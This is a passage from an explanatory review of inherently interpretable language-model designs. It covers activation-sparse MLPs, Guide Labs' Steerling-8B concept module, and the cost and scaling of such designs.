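In the story model described earlier, Korznikov and colleagues kept the weights dense but let only 8 neurons per layer fire at once. They measured readability by having GPT-4o-mini describe 100 neurons from texts that activated them, then use the descriptions to judge whether each neuron would fire on other texts. Its judgments were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with the same number of neurons scored 67%, so most of the improvement came from limiting how many fired at once.

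The main cost is width. The dense model with the same loss needed only 1,024 neurons per layer, an eighth as many. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the model's width, and K is the number allowed to fire. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the MLP about 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase.

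The circuits are small too. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to keep 95% of the probability the model gave to "eat". For 14 of 15 other prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to do the same, with a median of 12. These circuits cover only the MLPs, because the design doesn't change the attention heads.

A readable model can also be used to test other interpretability methods. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on one layer, then compared each dictionary's output vectors with those of the real neurons. The average cosine similarity between a dictionary vector and its closest match among the neurons was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder. This favours transcoders for studying MLPs, at least in a small model with very sparse activity.

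### Routing the output through named concepts

The company Guide Labs applied a different design to a model with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a transformer that fills in masked tokens a block at a time instead of always predicting the next one. Between its last layer and the output matrix, a concept module splits the final vector h into three parts:

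h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for about 33,700 named concepts, which come from automatic labels on the training text. The vector u is a similar sum for concepts the model learned by itself, and ε is the remainder. Each concept therefore adds its own term to every logit, so a user can see, for example, how much "Dessert" raised the logit for "cream". A user can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change the output.

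The sum is exact by definition because ε is whatever the concepts leave out, so it would be exact even if the concepts were useless. The size of ε is more informative. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reports that over 84% of the contribution to the output came from the concept module, and that dropping ε had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But that 84% includes concepts that were not given names, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 100,000 of these.

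The company also asked eight annotators to rate how well names for 34 concepts fitted words typical of the labelled text. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. This is good evidence that the automatic names suit the labelled text, but the annotators didn't check whether the model activates the concepts in the right places.

Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the average for similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Those models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the concept module itself lowers performance. Guide Labs therefore trained smaller models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute, and reports a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. These results come from the developer, which has an interest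 in showing that readable models can compete.

The module explains only the last step: it can show that "Dessert" made "cream" more likely, but not how the earlier layers activated "Dessert". A forum post, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even when the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the output, because their contributions are part of every logit. But the earlier layers could still select "cream" by some other route and activate "Dessert" as a result.

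### Does the cost fall, and does readability scale?

The extra parameters or compute a readable design needs depend largely on how much of the computation it makes readable. Steerling-8B's concept module takes up 4% of its parameters, and Guide Labs expects that share to fall below 1% in frontier models. But the module makes only the final vector readable. Sparse weights make every connection easier to trace, but they require hundreds of times as much compute.

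Better methods could reduce the extra computation that sparse models need. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights lowered its loss and made its circuits smaller. Sparse models also waste computation on neurons that never fire, which better training might avoid. But Gao and colleagues expect sparse models always to be less efficient than dense ones, because chips move and multiply numbers most efficiently in blocks. Among other things, they suggest training sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 to learn what kinds of circuit to look for in larger models. They also suggest bridging a frontier model to a sparse one only for a narrow topic such as deception.

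It is also unclear whether readability in small models carries over to larger ones. Guide Labs reports that its measures improved with size, but these apply to the concept module, not the layers before it. The sparse-weight models have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. More encouragingly, their sparse and dense models predicted largely the same tokens poorly. That hints at similar mechanisms, but the text could also just be unpredictable at those points.

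Replacing the transformer would not necessarily help. Nobody appears to have shown that state-space models, such as those built from Mamba-2 layers, are easier to read. Their parts are also learned matrices trained only to predict, and they have no attention weights to show which earlier tokens their information came from. Recurrent designs could also do more of their reasoning without outputting it as text.
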